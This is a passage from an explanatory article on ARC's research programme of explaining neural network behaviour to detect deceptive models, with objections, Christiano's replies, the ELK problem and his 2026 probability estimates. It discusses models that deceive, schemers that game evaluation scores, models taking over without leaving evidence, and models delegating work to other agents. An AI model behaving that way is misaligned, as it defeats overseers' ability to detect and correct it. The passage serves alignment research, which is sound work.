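The most serious problem concerned facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But if ARC accepts brute facts, it could also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and it would then have learned nothing about whether the model is deceptive.

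Christiano answered that ARC had changed its position. It had once been willing to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Now it accepts only facts about the data without explanation, and everything the network computes from them must be explained. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and the result should be more accurate than an estimate from playing games with the same effort. ARC also prefers simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but a statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, because it has to specify the model.

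The former researcher also worried that a search for explanations could waste its effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. The search could then use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the model's deception. Christiano replied that ARC now wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned and leaves unstructured details to the estimator. ARC no longer tries to decide which behaviours most deserve explaining. He acknowledged that it still has to choose which facts about the data to learn, and proposed learning whatever helps to predict the model's training score.

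A further objection was that the model might build another AI or hire people to do its work. An explanation based only on these agents' competence and desire to succeed cannot show whether they succeed honestly. Christiano agreed, writing that ARC's methods might help an AI align the systems it builds but could not guarantee that it would.

These replies make the plan clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious, and Christiano says they move the difficulty to an earlier stage. ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess-playing network by calling some of its behaviour a brute fact. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny ones, would be a huge milestone.

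The original ELK problem also remains. An estimator's output would never be a statement that a model is trying to take over, but a developer could use the estimator to predict how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when the model begins to try. This approach fails if the model can take over without leaving evidence that investigators could find, just as a perfect fake diamond would look real on the SmartVault's cameras. Christiano has ideas about how an estimator could refer to the cause of what people observe, such as a real diamond, but calls them far from complete.

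### Christiano's case for trying

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as executive director and explained why he thought the work was worthwhile. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, existing alignment and control methods will break down, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

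He thinks many of these methods could fail together. If capable models reliably learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers adjust the details, then research on those adjustments will not help. A mechanistic estimate might still help, because it could also cover a model's behavior in situations that developers cannot reproduce in a laboratory.

According to Christiano, ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

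If the two estimates were independent, there would be a 2 to 3 per cent chance that existing methods break down and ARC succeeds. Christiano thinks the next few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, which he considers exceptional for a project of ARC's size. He also expects that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

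Christiano chose the project by estimating how likely it is to be needed, how likely it is to work and how much it would help. He did not claim that other approaches are worthless because they could fail. As in 2021, he used probabilities to decide what to work on and worst cases to judge the methods. When a commenter asked in 2026 why models would not learn to game the explanations too, he answered that ARC would still check any algorithm against a model deliberately trying to get a good score, including a schemer that wanted the score in order to take over.
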